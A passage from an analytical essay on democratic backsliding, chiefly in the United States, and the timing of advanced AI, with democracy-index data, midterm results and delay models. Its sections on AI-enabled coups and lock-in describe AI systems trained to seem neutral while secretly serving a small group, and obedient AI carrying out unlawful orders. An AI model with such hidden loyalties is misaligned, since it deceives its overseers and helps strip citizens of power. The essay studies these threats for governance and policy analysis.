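| United States | 72% | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| China | 10% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Everywhere else | 18% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.50** | **0.63** |

The American decline alone lowers this index by 0.13 in one year. V-Dem's country average has fallen by only about 0.04 since 2012, and its GDP-weighted average took 25 years to fall by 0.22. The index would rise by the same 0.13 if the American score returned to its 2024 level.

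The assumptions affect the level of the index more than the size of its fall. The 2025 total would be 0.43 if the average score outside the United States and China were 0.1, and 0.56 if it were 0.8, but the fall would be 0.13 in both cases. If the United States had started with a score anywhere between 0.70 and 0.85, a 24% loss would have lowered the index by 0.12 to 0.15. With older figures from Epoch AI, which give the United States about three quarters of the performance of large AI computing clusters in May 2025 and China 15%, the total is 0.48.

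Control of AI could become less democratic if computing power moves to less democratic countries, or if the countries that already have it become less democratic. The index can be used to compare the two. At the 2024 scores, moving 18 percentage points of the world's computing power from the United States to China, nearly twice China's current share, would have lowered the index by about as much as the decline in American democracy did. By this measure, the state of American institutions is at least as serious a concern as China overtaking the United States.

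The index shows that anyone studying whether democratic decline bears on AI should look first at the United States. It is not an estimate of *p*, however, so a score of 0.57 doesn't mean that courts, voters or Congress would have a 57% chance of stopping a president who misused AI.

### How far American democracy has fallen

Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy. They describe Donald Trump's second term as a concentration of power in the presidency at a speed unprecedented in modern history. The score for legislative constraints on the president fell the most, dropping by a third in 2025 to its lowest point in over a century. No other country's score for legislative oversight of the executive fell as much that year. Scores for equality before the law and freedom of expression are at their lowest in 60 years. The electoral parts of the index remained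 stable.

Weaker constraints from Congress explain only part of the 24% fall in the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI). V-Dem counts legislative constraints as one of three parts of the index's liberal component, so a one-third drop in that score alone would lower the LDI by about 8% in a country that starts near 0.75. Most of the fall must have come from weaker courts, civil liberties and free expression.

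Other organisations report a smaller decline in US democracy than V-Dem does. Freedom House still rates the United States as Free, with a score in the low 80s out of 100. The Economist Intelligence Unit lowered the country's score by only 0.2 points out of 10 in 2025. Different methods explain some of the difference. A Congress that stops investigating the president affects only a few of Freedom House's 25 questions, while V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index gives checks on the executive much more weight. That weighting suits the question about AI because a president with advanced AI could do a great deal of harm between elections.

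Bright Line Watch's regular surveys, in which political scientists rate American democracy from 0 to 100, show when the decline happened.

| Survey | Average expert rating |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 67 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 58 |
| February to March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

According to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the July rating was the highest of Trump's second term and about equal to the lowest of his first. The same experts recently gave Poland 63, Mexico 60 and Canada 88. Bright Line Watch surveyed 492 political scientists again in October and described the overall pattern as an unprecedented decline followed by a partial rebound. The average rating had regained five of the seven points by the start of 2026, so V-Dem's data, which stop at the end of 2025, miss only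 the later part of the recovery.

The experts disagree about what kind of system the country now has. In July, 55% said it had free and fair elections but only moderate checks on those in power, while 41% said it had unfair elections and weak checks. Only 3% thought the checks were strong.

### Objections to V-Dem's reading

V-Dem puts American democracy back at its 1965 level, when southern states still kept many Black citizens from voting. Nord and colleagues say the two situations are fundamentally different. An index can give the same score to a country that excludes many voters but restrains its president and to one that lets them vote but doesn't restrain its president. Equal scores therefore don't necessarily mean the index is wrong, but they are a poor guide to what life was like in either year.

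The score for legislative constraints may also partly reflect which party controls Congress. Through 2025 the president's own party held both chambers and had little wish to investigate him. A Congress that chooses not to use its powers can start using them after the next election, unlike one that has lost them. This distinction would not have helped anyone who needed Congress to restrain the president in 2025, but it matters a good deal for predicting whether Congress could do so in 2028.

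Political scientists may be too pessimistic about Trump. Bright Line Watch adjusts some of its experts' forecasts because they have been too pessimistic in the past. Legal experts also see a decline, however. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) describes a survey of federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors, who judged the rule of law to be at its lowest in at least a decade and pointed to politicised law enforcement and executive overreach. They could share the political scientists' biases, but the judges among them also see directly how the government behaves in court.

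A substantial decline in American democracy in 2025 is hard to deny, but V-Dem's figure of 24% is probably near the high end of plausible estimates. Bright Line Watch's ratings fell by about 13% between November 2024 and around the start of 2026, although the two scales are not strictly comparable.

### What the midterm elections tested

V-Dem's finding that elections had remained stable faced a serious test on 3 November 2026. Boston 25 News' *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but still exceeds Republicans'* (2026) reported that before the vote, the Trump administration had tried to expand federal authority over elections through executive action and lawsuits, so far without success. CIVICUS's *USA* (2026) reported that a weakened Voting Rights Act had opened the way to aggressive gerrymandering, that armed agents had questioned voters, and that the government had invited no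 international observers. In *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere*, Rakich (2026) found that the experts thought federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn a result.

The president's party lost heavily in the 2026 midterms. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority in a general election since 1990, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They also went from 47 Senate seats to 56. Trump accepted the results. Brendan Nyhan, co-director of Bright Line Watch, told Langfitt (2026) in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* that the group's experts had widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the results, but that did not happen.

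The political scientist Steven Levitsky, who in 2015 had doubted that there was a global democratic recession, told Langfitt that the administration had tried about two dozen ways to tilt the election and that none had worked. He credited the courts, which often blocked its moves, and the lawyers who brought the cases. The election result is better evidence than an expert rating because the government tried to protect its majorities and lost them anyway.

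But a landslide is an easier test than a close election. Nyhan thought the result was hard to deny because it was so clear. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports that two Republican members of the House conceded after losing by about 330 and 280 votes, which is encouraging, but neither seat decided control of the chamber. Nobody knows how the president would have responded if control of Congress had depended on a few hundred ballots. Nyhan also thinks voters were judging the economy and the war in Iran more than defending democracy, which fits the experiments in which voters cared more about policy than about democratic principles.

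The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027 and will mostly be able to block policy, not enact it. It can investigate the administration and withhold money, and the Senate can reject nominees. Trump pointed out that he still has the veto (Reuters, *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, and the Democrats are about 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

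The Supreme Court has also widened the president's control of the executive branch. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it struck down legal protections that kept the heads of independent agencies from being fired. At least three in four of Bright Line Watch's experts consider the ruling a threat to democracy. The case concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate AI companies. A president can now more easily fire officials who investigate a company he favours or refuse to pursue one he dislikes.

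The 2028 presidential election matters more than the midterms for any AI that arrives after January 2029. In July, the experts expected American democracy to rate 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins, 67 if the winner is a Republican whom Trump has not endorsed, and 49 if the winner is one he has. With a current rating of 60, and ignoring the less likely middle case, the expected rating in 2032 is higher than today's unless the Trump-endorsed candidate's chance of winning is above about 52%:

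**(72 − 60) / (72 − 49) ≈ 0.52**

By the experts' estimates, delaying advanced AI until after the 2028 election is close to an even bet for American democracy, with a large possible gain or loss. The estimates do not imply a steady decline in which each year of waiting does more harm. The experts made them before the midterms, and their political preferences may widen the gap between their estimates for the candidates.

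### The case for democracies reaching advanced AI first

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has argued in several essays that democracies should be the first to build very powerful AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy by default, since it will improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy.

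Amodei argues in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that a country with even a short lead in AI may be able to keep it, because AI systems can help build better ones. He expects that if China obtained millions of advanced chips, both it and the United States would have very powerful AI, and he fears that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is more cautious about democracies. Amodei names the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest concern, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies among those that might use AI to seize power. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence agencies on their own people. AI could weaken those safeguards because so few people would need to operate it, and he notes that some safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He would let democracies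 use AI for defence but not for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from restrictions on them, so Amodei is not a neutral judge. But readers can assess his argument without trusting him. It compares two possible leaders and requires the leading democracy to still be much more accountable than its rival. It does not depend on a worldwide decline in democracy.

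### Whether the United States is a safe place to build it

A critic could share all of Amodei's fears about China and still object to building advanced AI in the United States now, because the American institutions that have weakened most are the ones that would have to stop a president from misusing it. Companies would be giving new means of surveillance and coercion to an executive that Congress has barely supervised, while 41% of surveyed political scientists think the country no longer has fair elections. On this view, rapid progress in AI strengthens whoever is president, and the country's status as a democracy gives little protection.

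Voters can still remove the American government, as they showed in 2026 by taking Congress away from the president's party. The president is also unlikely to gain control of advanced AI unopposed, because courts, state governments and AI companies can resist. If American developers stopped, others would eventually build the technology under governments with fewer restraints.

That answer is a stronger argument against abandoning AI than against delaying it, since a delay might let advanced AI arrive under a better-restrained president. The decline in American democracy is a reason to hurry only if it is expected to continue, and the recovery in expert ratings and the midterm results are both reasons not to assume it will. A delay could also last until certain conditions are met, rather than for a fixed time. For instance, Congress could use the delay to write rules on how the government may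 use AI, although Trump could veto them.

### Whether American control would be better than Chinese control

Another objection is that American control of transformative AI may be no better for the world than Chinese control. About 96% of people live outside the United States and cannot vote in its elections. An American president answers to Americans, who may not mind what AI does to foreigners. The midterms give some support to this worry, since Reuters reported that voters were angry about the war with Iran particularly because it had raised their cost of living. And if AI gave a handful of people lasting power, the constitution they rose under would soon stop mattering, so the relevant comparison would be between particular leaders, not systems of government.

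The strongest reply is that the American government's mistakes are easier to correct. Americans can publish evidence that their government is misusing AI, sue it, and vote for its opponents, and foreigners often benefit from the same newspapers and courts. Chinese citizens have no competitive national election and very little freedom to criticise their leaders. On the approximate scores used above, the United States is still further from China's LDI (a gap of 0.53) than from a perfect score of 1 (a gap of 0.43). This is a good reason to prefer American control while those restraints work, but a much weaker one if AI makes them irrelevant.

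The gap between the two countries' scores also shrank by a quarter in one year, from about 0.71 in 2024, entirely because the American score fell. LDI scores do not measure how good the long-run future would be, and the true loss could be larger or smaller. But someone who favoured an American lead on democratic grounds in 2024 has a weaker reason to favour it now. Restoring American institutions would strengthen that reason, even if no new data centres were built.

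### Leading China without hurrying

Even if the United States should be ahead of China, it does not follow that AI should arrive sooner, because a lead is the difference between two dates. Suppose the United States would reach transformative AI in 2030 and China in 2033. If both speed up by two years, the dates become 2028 and 2031. The American lead is still three years, but everyone has two fewer years to prepare. If the United States instead slows China down by two years and uses that time to be careful, the dates become 2032 and 2035, and the lead is again three years.

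| Change | American lead over China | Date when AI first arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Only American developers speed up | Longer | Earlier |
| Both countries speed up equally | Unchanged | Earlier |
| Chip controls slow China | Longer | Unchanged |
| Only American developers pause | Shorter | Later |
| Both countries pause equally | Unchanged | Later |

Amodei makes this separation in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. His earlier essay put more emphasis on building quickly. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, attacked the earlier essay's argument in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control AI more capable than people, so a race to build it would end with humans losing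 control, whichever country was in front. If he is right, a lead is valuable only to the extent that the leading country uses it to delay building such AI.

If China is catching up and nothing else can hold it back, staying ahead requires hurrying, because any delay shrinks the lead. Chip supply suggests that this is not an urgent problem over the next two years, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to shrink relative to Nvidia's if China cannot get foreign memory. However, Chinese developers can also catch up by copying published methods, stealing secrets or using their computing power more efficiently. Over two decades the balance could change completely, as one of Forethought's contributors assumed. The risk of losing the lead to China is therefore a much stronger argument against a twenty-year delay than against a two-year one.

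## Whether advanced AI would preserve democracy or end it

An American lead in AI protects democracy only if the United States is still a democracy once it has the technology. The argument for haste assumes that it would be, because its last premise is that AI locks in the political conditions that exist when it arrives. If AI instead lets rulers stop answering to voters, building it in a democracy offers much less protection, and a weakened democracy may be a dangerous place to build it.

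### How a regime could become permanent

Regimes usually end because rulers die, successors want different things, soldiers and officials rebel, or foreign enemies invade. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all human intellectual work, could remove most of these causes. They call a feature of the world locked in when the range of its likely long-run outcomes shrinks sharply. Laws and leaders may still change afterwards, but only within that narrower range.

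Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, summarises their argument with the example of a dominant government that wants to keep a constitution forever. The government would:

1. train an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal;
2. make every military and police robot obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal robots, and defer to the AGI in disputes;
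3. store copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody can destroy it;
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. The procedure would work just as well for a constitution that gave one family absolute power.

He also describes how advanced technology could remove other causes of political change.

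| What has ended or changed regimes | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Medicine that stops ageing, or an AI that closely imitates the ruler |
| The next generation has different values | People choose the preferences of their children and of the AI systems they build |
| Officials or soldiers rebel | Loyal AI systems do their work |
| New technology upsets the balance of power | Little remains to discover, and AI predicts most disruptions |
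| Foreign powers compete or invade | One country dominates the world, or defence becomes far easier than attack |

With this technology, Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator might not even need surveillance if the population had been designed to approve of the regime.

A ruler would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

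A ruler could keep power permanently only if each period were safer than the last. Suppose the ruler has a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before but carries half the risk. The chance of never losing power is then about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the regime would have a 35% chance of lasting about 10,000 years, but it would almost certainly fall eventually.

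The same process could favour democracy. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. MacAskill suggests that if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders may have shaped the very distant future. People who want AI to arrive while democracies are strong hope for something like this.

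### Doubts about lock-in

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called his own early discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in*. *AGI and Lock-In* is much more thorough, but it mainly covers whether lock-in is technically possible. MacAskill is far from certain that lock-in will happen, and he expects the variance in how valuable the future might be to fall by only about a third this century.

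Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), object that *AGI and Lock-In* deliberately sets institutions aside. The latter paper's argument requires a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power, and no such institution has ever existed. Goldstein and Salib do not see how one would emerge from a liberal democracy, where elections, separate branches of government and individual rights make it hard for anyone to become that powerful. Rival groups could ask AI to enforce a permanent bargain between them, but they already have contracts and laws, and might not want a bargain that nobody could change.

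MacAskill partly answers this in his Forethought essay, arguing that a government could lock in its rule at home without dominating the world, as long as it could hold off foreign rivals. And backsliding weakens the restraints that Goldstein and Salib rely on.

All these schemes require engineers to give an AI a goal and verify that it keeps that goal for centuries, which may not be possible. If they can't, a ruler who tries may lose power to the AI. That loss could also be permanent, but it would not preserve the earlier political conditions.

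Democracies also have less reason than dictators to make their arrangements permanent. People who lose an election accept the result partly because they expect another chance. The delay formula ignored this difference and used the same probability of lock-in, *L*, for every government. Suppose instead that democracies always leave the future open, while unaccountable rulers lock it in with probability *L*. The cost of a delay becomes:

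**L × (N − B) × [p(t) − p(t + d)]**

Here *N* is the value of a future without lock-in, and *B* is the value of one locked in by people who answer to nobody. The timing of AI can therefore matter even if AI never locks in democracy, because AI could make dictatorship permanent. The formula still assumes that a country that is democratic when AI arrives stays democratic.

### Citizens whom the government no longer needs

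Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has argued that automation pushes countries towards dictatorship. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes, and serve in the army and police. Citizens can therefore strike or refuse to fire on protesters, which gives rulers a reason to share power with them. If machines do all the work, rulers can ignore these threats.

Garfinkel estimated about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in a proper democracy a thousand years from now than today, assuming at least a million people still exist and largely govern themselves. He said he had not thought the number through rigorously. He also conceded that humans might lose control to AI soon after full automation, which would make the question almost meaningless. If the transition were short, democracy might survive it through inertia.

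*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews historical research on why elites gave other people the vote. One explanation is that as the gap between rich and poor narrowed, the rich had less to fear from voters who wanted to redistribute wealth. Those who could move their money abroad had even less to fear. AI could reverse this if a few companies or people own most of the computing power. Voters would then have more reason to tax these owners, which would give the owners more reason to resist democracy.

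Governments also needed soldiers. Most European countries that introduced universal suffrage did so around major wars, when they were asking ordinary people to risk their lives and pay higher taxes. Employers needed educated workers, whose skills gave them bargaining power. Automated weapons and AI workers would reduce the need for both.

Von Knebel also thinks AI could remove some of the advantages that helped democracies outperform dictatorships. For instance, the Soviet Union could not process enough information to plan its economy well, but a dictatorship with advanced AI might be able to.

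The historical evidence is too weak to show that democracy needs these conditions to survive. Von Knebel acknowledges that the samples are small and many other factors changed at the same time. The review also focuses on transitions that rulers led or helped along and leaves out revolutions, so it is more likely to find that rulers shared power out of self-interest. And a condition that helped create democracy may not be necessary to keep it. For example, many European countries ended conscription after the Cold War without taking away anyone's vote.

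In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AI could make the state either too strong or too weak. They start from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain it. A state outside the corridor is either a "despotic Leviathan", which dominates society, or an "absent Leviathan", which is too weak to protect anyone's rights.

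AI could strengthen the state by making surveillance cheap and enforcement nearly perfect. Many laws are tolerable because officials use discretion. Human drivers, for example, often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and the police usually let them. When Tesla's self-driving software did the same, American regulators required a recall in 2022. A government that enforced every law this strictly could find a reason to punish almost anyone. AI officials might also lack the motivations and loyalties of human civil servants.

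AI could weaken the state if private groups used it to hide money, invent identities or organise outside the law. Bullock and colleagues also see ways for it to strengthen democracy, such as consulting millions of citizens on a policy. They do not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. But in a country whose president is already escaping checks on presidential power, the immediate danger is that AI would make the state more powerful.

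AI might also end some democracies but not others. Let *s* be the probability that a country that is a working democracy when AI arrives remains one afterwards. The cost of a delay in the original formula becomes:

**L × V × [s(t) × p(t) − s(t + d) × p(t + d)]**

Suppose that during a delay, *p* falls from 90% to 85% because democracy declines, but *s* rises from 60% to 70% because governments prepare. The probability of a democratic outcome rises from 54% to about 60%, so the delay helps overall.

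### Whether liberal institutions can adapt

Goldstein and Salib think democracy would have a good chance of surviving advanced AI. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industrialisation would put pressure on wages and concentrate wealth, but did not foresee that democratic governments would respond by creating welfare states. They expect voters who lose their jobs to AI to demand redistribution too, in far larger numbers.

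Their argument relies partly on selectorate theory, which explains how leaders spend money by whose support they need. A dictator needs only a small group, so buying its loyalty with private favours is cheap. An elected leader needs roughly half the voters, which makes it cheaper to provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads, schools and research. This remains true even if voters no longer work, as long as their votes still decide who governs.

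Others worry that a government funded by taxes on AI would resemble a Gulf monarchy, which relies on oil income and has little need for its citizens' consent. Goldstein and Salib reply that the classic theory of such states is about income that comes from abroad and takes only a few people to collect. If citizens own the AI systems, the government still needs their cooperation to raise revenue. Even if one private company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government to tax it heavily or take it over.

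Their argument is weakest if the government owns the only advanced AI. They list this as one of several possible ownership arrangements and accept that democracy might work very differently under it.

Norway has enormous oil wealth and a government that still responds to its people, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. This suggests that a government that suddenly needs its citizens less can remain accountable if they already control it, which supports the premise that political conditions matter when advanced AI arrives. However, oil did not give Norway's leaders a way to replace their soldiers, as advanced AI might.

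Goldstein and Salib also accept that democracies will need new rules, perhaps radical ones. If AI systems could vote, for example, someone could win an election by buying enough computers to run millions of them. A constitution could deny the vote to systems that simply serve their owners, cap the share of votes that AI systems can cast, or limit how fast they can multiply.

This optimism depends on having time to adapt. The welfare state took decades to develop, and AI may change society much faster than factories did. It also depends on leaders continuing to obey election results. Goldstein and Salib explain well why an elected leader would have to keep serving voters after automation. They are less convincing on why a leader with an automated army would have to accept losing an election.

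### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace many of the people whose cooperation a coup now requires. Anyone who seizes power today needs help from many people, including soldiers, officials and technical experts, any of whom may refuse. In December 2024, for example, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but within hours legislators got inside and voted to end it.

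A head of government could end democracy by openly making AI systems loyal to himself. He might present this as ordinary command over the armed forces, since soldiers are also supposed to follow orders. But soldiers can refuse an illegal order, while an AI built only to obey would carry it out.

People at an AI company might also train a system to appear neutral while secretly serving them. If the army and government agencies adopted the system, and it helped build its successors, the hidden loyalty could spread long before anyone exploited it.

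A small group, such as company executives, officials or both, could also gain an advantage by having sole access to the most capable AI. Even if the AI had no hidden loyalties, the group could use millions of copies of it to plan strategy, break into computer networks or design weapons, while its opponents had nothing comparable.

These scenarios are hypothetical. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post, describes AI-enabled coups as a convincing but newly formulated threat that researchers have barely begun to study empirically. It lists audits for secret loyalties and better security during training among the possible protections.

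### Why backsliding makes such a coup easier

The case for delay builds on these scenarios, though few people have stated it in full. Many safeguards against an AI-enabled coup depend on the institutions that backsliding weakens.

A legislature can refuse to fund a military AI system until it is satisfied that the system will reject unlawful orders. It can also ask which officials have access to the most capable models. A legislature that has stopped questioning the president is unlikely to do either, and may learn about a system only after the army already relies on it.

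Courts decide what counts as an unlawful order. Developers could train military AI to follow the law even when the president tells it not to, but this offers little protection if judges loyal to the president declare his orders lawful. An AI trained this way could then help carry out a coup because the courts had approved it.

Career civil servants can refuse improper instructions, keep records and warn the press. A president who has already replaced them with loyalists faces less resistance to handing their jobs to AI. Inexperienced loyalists often govern badly, which is one of the main drawbacks of a purge. Capable AI could remove that drawback by supplying the skills of the dismissed officials.

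Suppose two countries are about to give advanced AI to their armies and police. Both held fair elections last year. One has working checks on its president, and the other's president has spent several years removing them.

| | Sound democracy | President concentrating power |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how the army and police use AI | The legislature, after public debate | The president's appointees |
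| Whom the systems obey | The law, with several institutions checking | The president |
| What happens if he gives an unlawful order | A court blocks it, or officials expose it | A friendly court approves it |
| Who can check the systems for secret loyalties | Independent inspectors | Officials he can dismiss |
| What happens if he loses the next election | His successor takes control of the systems | The systems may keep him in office |

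These countries might have similar scores on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, yet they would face very different risks from AI. The United States has features of both, since Congress barely restrained the president in 2025 but voters can still remove his party from power.

A sound democracy would still face some danger. Honest inspectors could miss an AI system's secret loyalty, and a company might hide its most capable system from a well-run government. But more people would have the authority and motive to look for problems.

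Delay could help the second country. If the president leaves office and his successors restore the courts and the legislature before AI arrives, the country will face AI with safeguards like those of the first. If AI arrives while he is still removing those safeguards, it could make a temporary concentration of power permanent. Earlier elected strongmen could lose office because they still depended on soldiers and officials who might abandon them.

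### A low level and a falling trend

Democracy indices show that democracy is at a lower level than it used to be and has been falling. The low level is a reason to delay advanced AI, because safeguards are weak now and have room to improve, but the decline is a reason to develop it sooner, because safeguards may be even weaker later.

Neither fact is enough by itself, because the case for waiting or hurrying depends on how democracy changes during the delay.

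Suppose that a democracy will either improve or decline in that time. Let *now*, *better* and *worse* be the probabilities that it would survive the arrival of AI today, after an improvement and after a decline. A delay helps if the chance of improvement is greater than:

**(now − worse) / (better − worse)**

The table uses invented figures for two countries.

| Country | Now | After improvement | After decline | Delay helps if the chance of improvement exceeds |
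|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound democracy | 80% | 85% | 50% | 86% |
| Weakened democracy | 40% | 80% | 30% | 20% |

The sound democracy has little to gain and much to lose from delaying advanced AI. The weakened one has already lost most of its protection, so even a modest chance of recovery can justify a delay. Democracies that break down have recovered about half the time, which would be more than enough in this example if recovery came before the delay ended.

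A weakened democracy can still have a lot to lose. If further decline would cut its chance of surviving AI to 10% rather than to 30%, the chance of improvement would have to exceed 43% for waiting to be better. If decline were certain, hurrying would be better than waiting, but it would still mean building AI in a country more likely than not to lose its democracy as a result.

Past backsliding can be an argument against rushing advanced AI. If a president has gained control of the courts, the legislature and the civil service, that is a reason not to give the government large numbers of obedient machines soon. Someone who accepts this and still wants AI to arrive quickly must expect democracy to weaken further and think that enough safeguards remain for an early arrival to go well.

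A country can become better prepared for AI without its democracy score rising. It could require several officials to approve major uses of military AI, let independent experts inspect the systems, or give opposition parties access to AI as capable as the government's. Better preparation is one reason Forethought contributor Mia rated a coup in the United States less likely if AI arrives later. A country could also become less safe while its score rose if its army and police adopted AI faster than its legislature wrote rules for it.

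## How the effect depends on the length and enforcement of a delay

Democracy can change much less in two years than in fifty, so the political risk of delaying AI depends on how long the delay lasts. It also depends on how governments enforce the delay, because enforcement could concentrate power even if democracy were otherwise stable.

### Extending the recent decline

The simplest forecast is that V-Dem's averages will keep falling as fast as they have since their peaks. The table applies those rates to the 2025 levels from Nord and colleagues.

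| Weighting of the average | Level in 2025 | Fall per year | Loss in 2 years | Loss in 10 years | Loss in 50 years | Level after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every country | 0.37 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| By population | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| By GDP | 0.38 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.45 | −0.07 |

The fifty-year results make no sense. The average person would live in a country with about half China's current score, and the GDP-weighted average would fall below zero, which the scale does not allow. A straight-line projection is unrealistic over this period because the scores of harsh dictatorships have little room to fall and because declines end.

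The same method would have failed badly at the last peak, in 2003. The population-weighted average had risen by about 0.12 since 1978, and extending that rise would have given a forecast of about 0.49 for 2025, when the actual level was 0.27. Even a ten-year forecast would have been at least 0.05 too high, because the average never again reached its 2003 level. That error is as large as the ten-year loss in the table.

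The two-year figures are more believable. At recent rates, the world averages would fall by only 0.006 to 0.018 in two years. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to align AI better with human values.

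Others think a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". The ten-year column is closer to that proposal, but the forecast is much less reliable over ten years.

World averages also hide sudden changes in single countries. In its release statement for the latest data, V-Dem finds that democracy was fairly stable in the vast majority of countries between 2024 and 2025, but the American LDI score fell by 0.18. Mauritius, South Korea and Sri Lanka improved significantly in the same year. A short delay could therefore matter politically if it coincided with a sharp fall or recovery of democracy in a country that leads in AI, a change that could not be predicted by extrapolating the world average in a straight line.

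### Three paths through a delay

The delay formula multiplies the chance of lock-in (*L*), the value at stake (*V*) and the fall in *p*, the chance that those who control AI answer to a working liberal democracy. In this example, *L* is 50%, *V* is 100 points, and *p* would be 60% if AI arrived on time. These numbers and the three paths in the table are invented.

| Path | *p* after 2 years | *p* after 10 years | Cost of a 2-year delay | Cost of a 10-year delay |
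|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued decline | 58% | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| Plateau | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery after a low point | 56% | 68% | 2 | −4 |

A negative cost means the delay helps. On the recovery path, a two-year delay is the worst in the table relative to its length, because AI arrives at the low point. A ten-year delay gains 4 points. If the low point had already passed when the delay began, even a two-year delay would help.

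Changing *L* or *V* changes the size of these losses but not their sign. If *L* were 10% instead of 50%, every figure in the last two columns would be a fifth as large, and the plateau would still cause no loss.

Eastern Europe is a real example of a plateau. A V-Dem report quoted in IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates* found that democracy for the region's average citizen had declined from the mid-1990s and then stabilised at around its 1990 level, but 65% of the region's people were living in electoral autocracies.

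If the three paths are equally likely, the expected political loss is 1 point for a two-year delay and only about 0.3 points for a ten-year delay. The example shows that a longer delay does not always have a larger expected loss, though different numbers could reverse the order. The possible gains and losses both grow with time, and whether they cancel out depends on how likely a recovery is.

Better preparation could also offset a decline in *p*. Suppose a working democracy has a 60% chance of surviving the arrival of AI today. On the path of continued decline, new safeguards would have to raise that chance to 62% for a two-year delay to break even, and to 72% for a ten-year delay. Two points is a modest target for two years, provided that governments use the time to prepare.

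### The trade-off in Bostrom's model

Bostrom weighs the deaths that occur during a delay against progress in safety. He compares humanity to a patient with serious heart disease who is considering a risky operation. If the patient waits, surgeons may become more skilful, but the disease could kill the patient first.

His basic model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, so their yearly risk of death is 1 in 40. If superintelligence arrives safely, their life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If it goes wrong, everyone dies. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is:

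**(1 / r) × ln[c × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]**

Here *c* is the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence is launched today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch. "ln" is the natural logarithm. If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

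The formula gives the point at which another year of safety research would save no more expected life than ordinary deaths would take in that year. If research cuts the danger by 10% a year, that point comes when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to about 19%. This risk is still enormous, but in the model it is worth taking because success would bring such long lives.

Political decline could enter the model by raising the death rate, *m₀*, since wars and repression kill people. Bostrom lists war and the destabilisation of political processes among the dangers that AI systems just short of superintelligence might create. If the death rate doubled at that stage, he finds, the best pause would be somewhat shorter. But a model that counts only deaths would not capture political decline that kills nobody, such as a president taking control of the courts.

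The other way is to treat political decline as a risk of losing the benefits. Suppose each year of waiting brings a 1% chance that power passes to rulers who would keep the benefits of superintelligence from everyone else. Adding this 1% to *m₀* closely approximates the effect. The table compares the results with Bostrom's own, from his online version of the paper.

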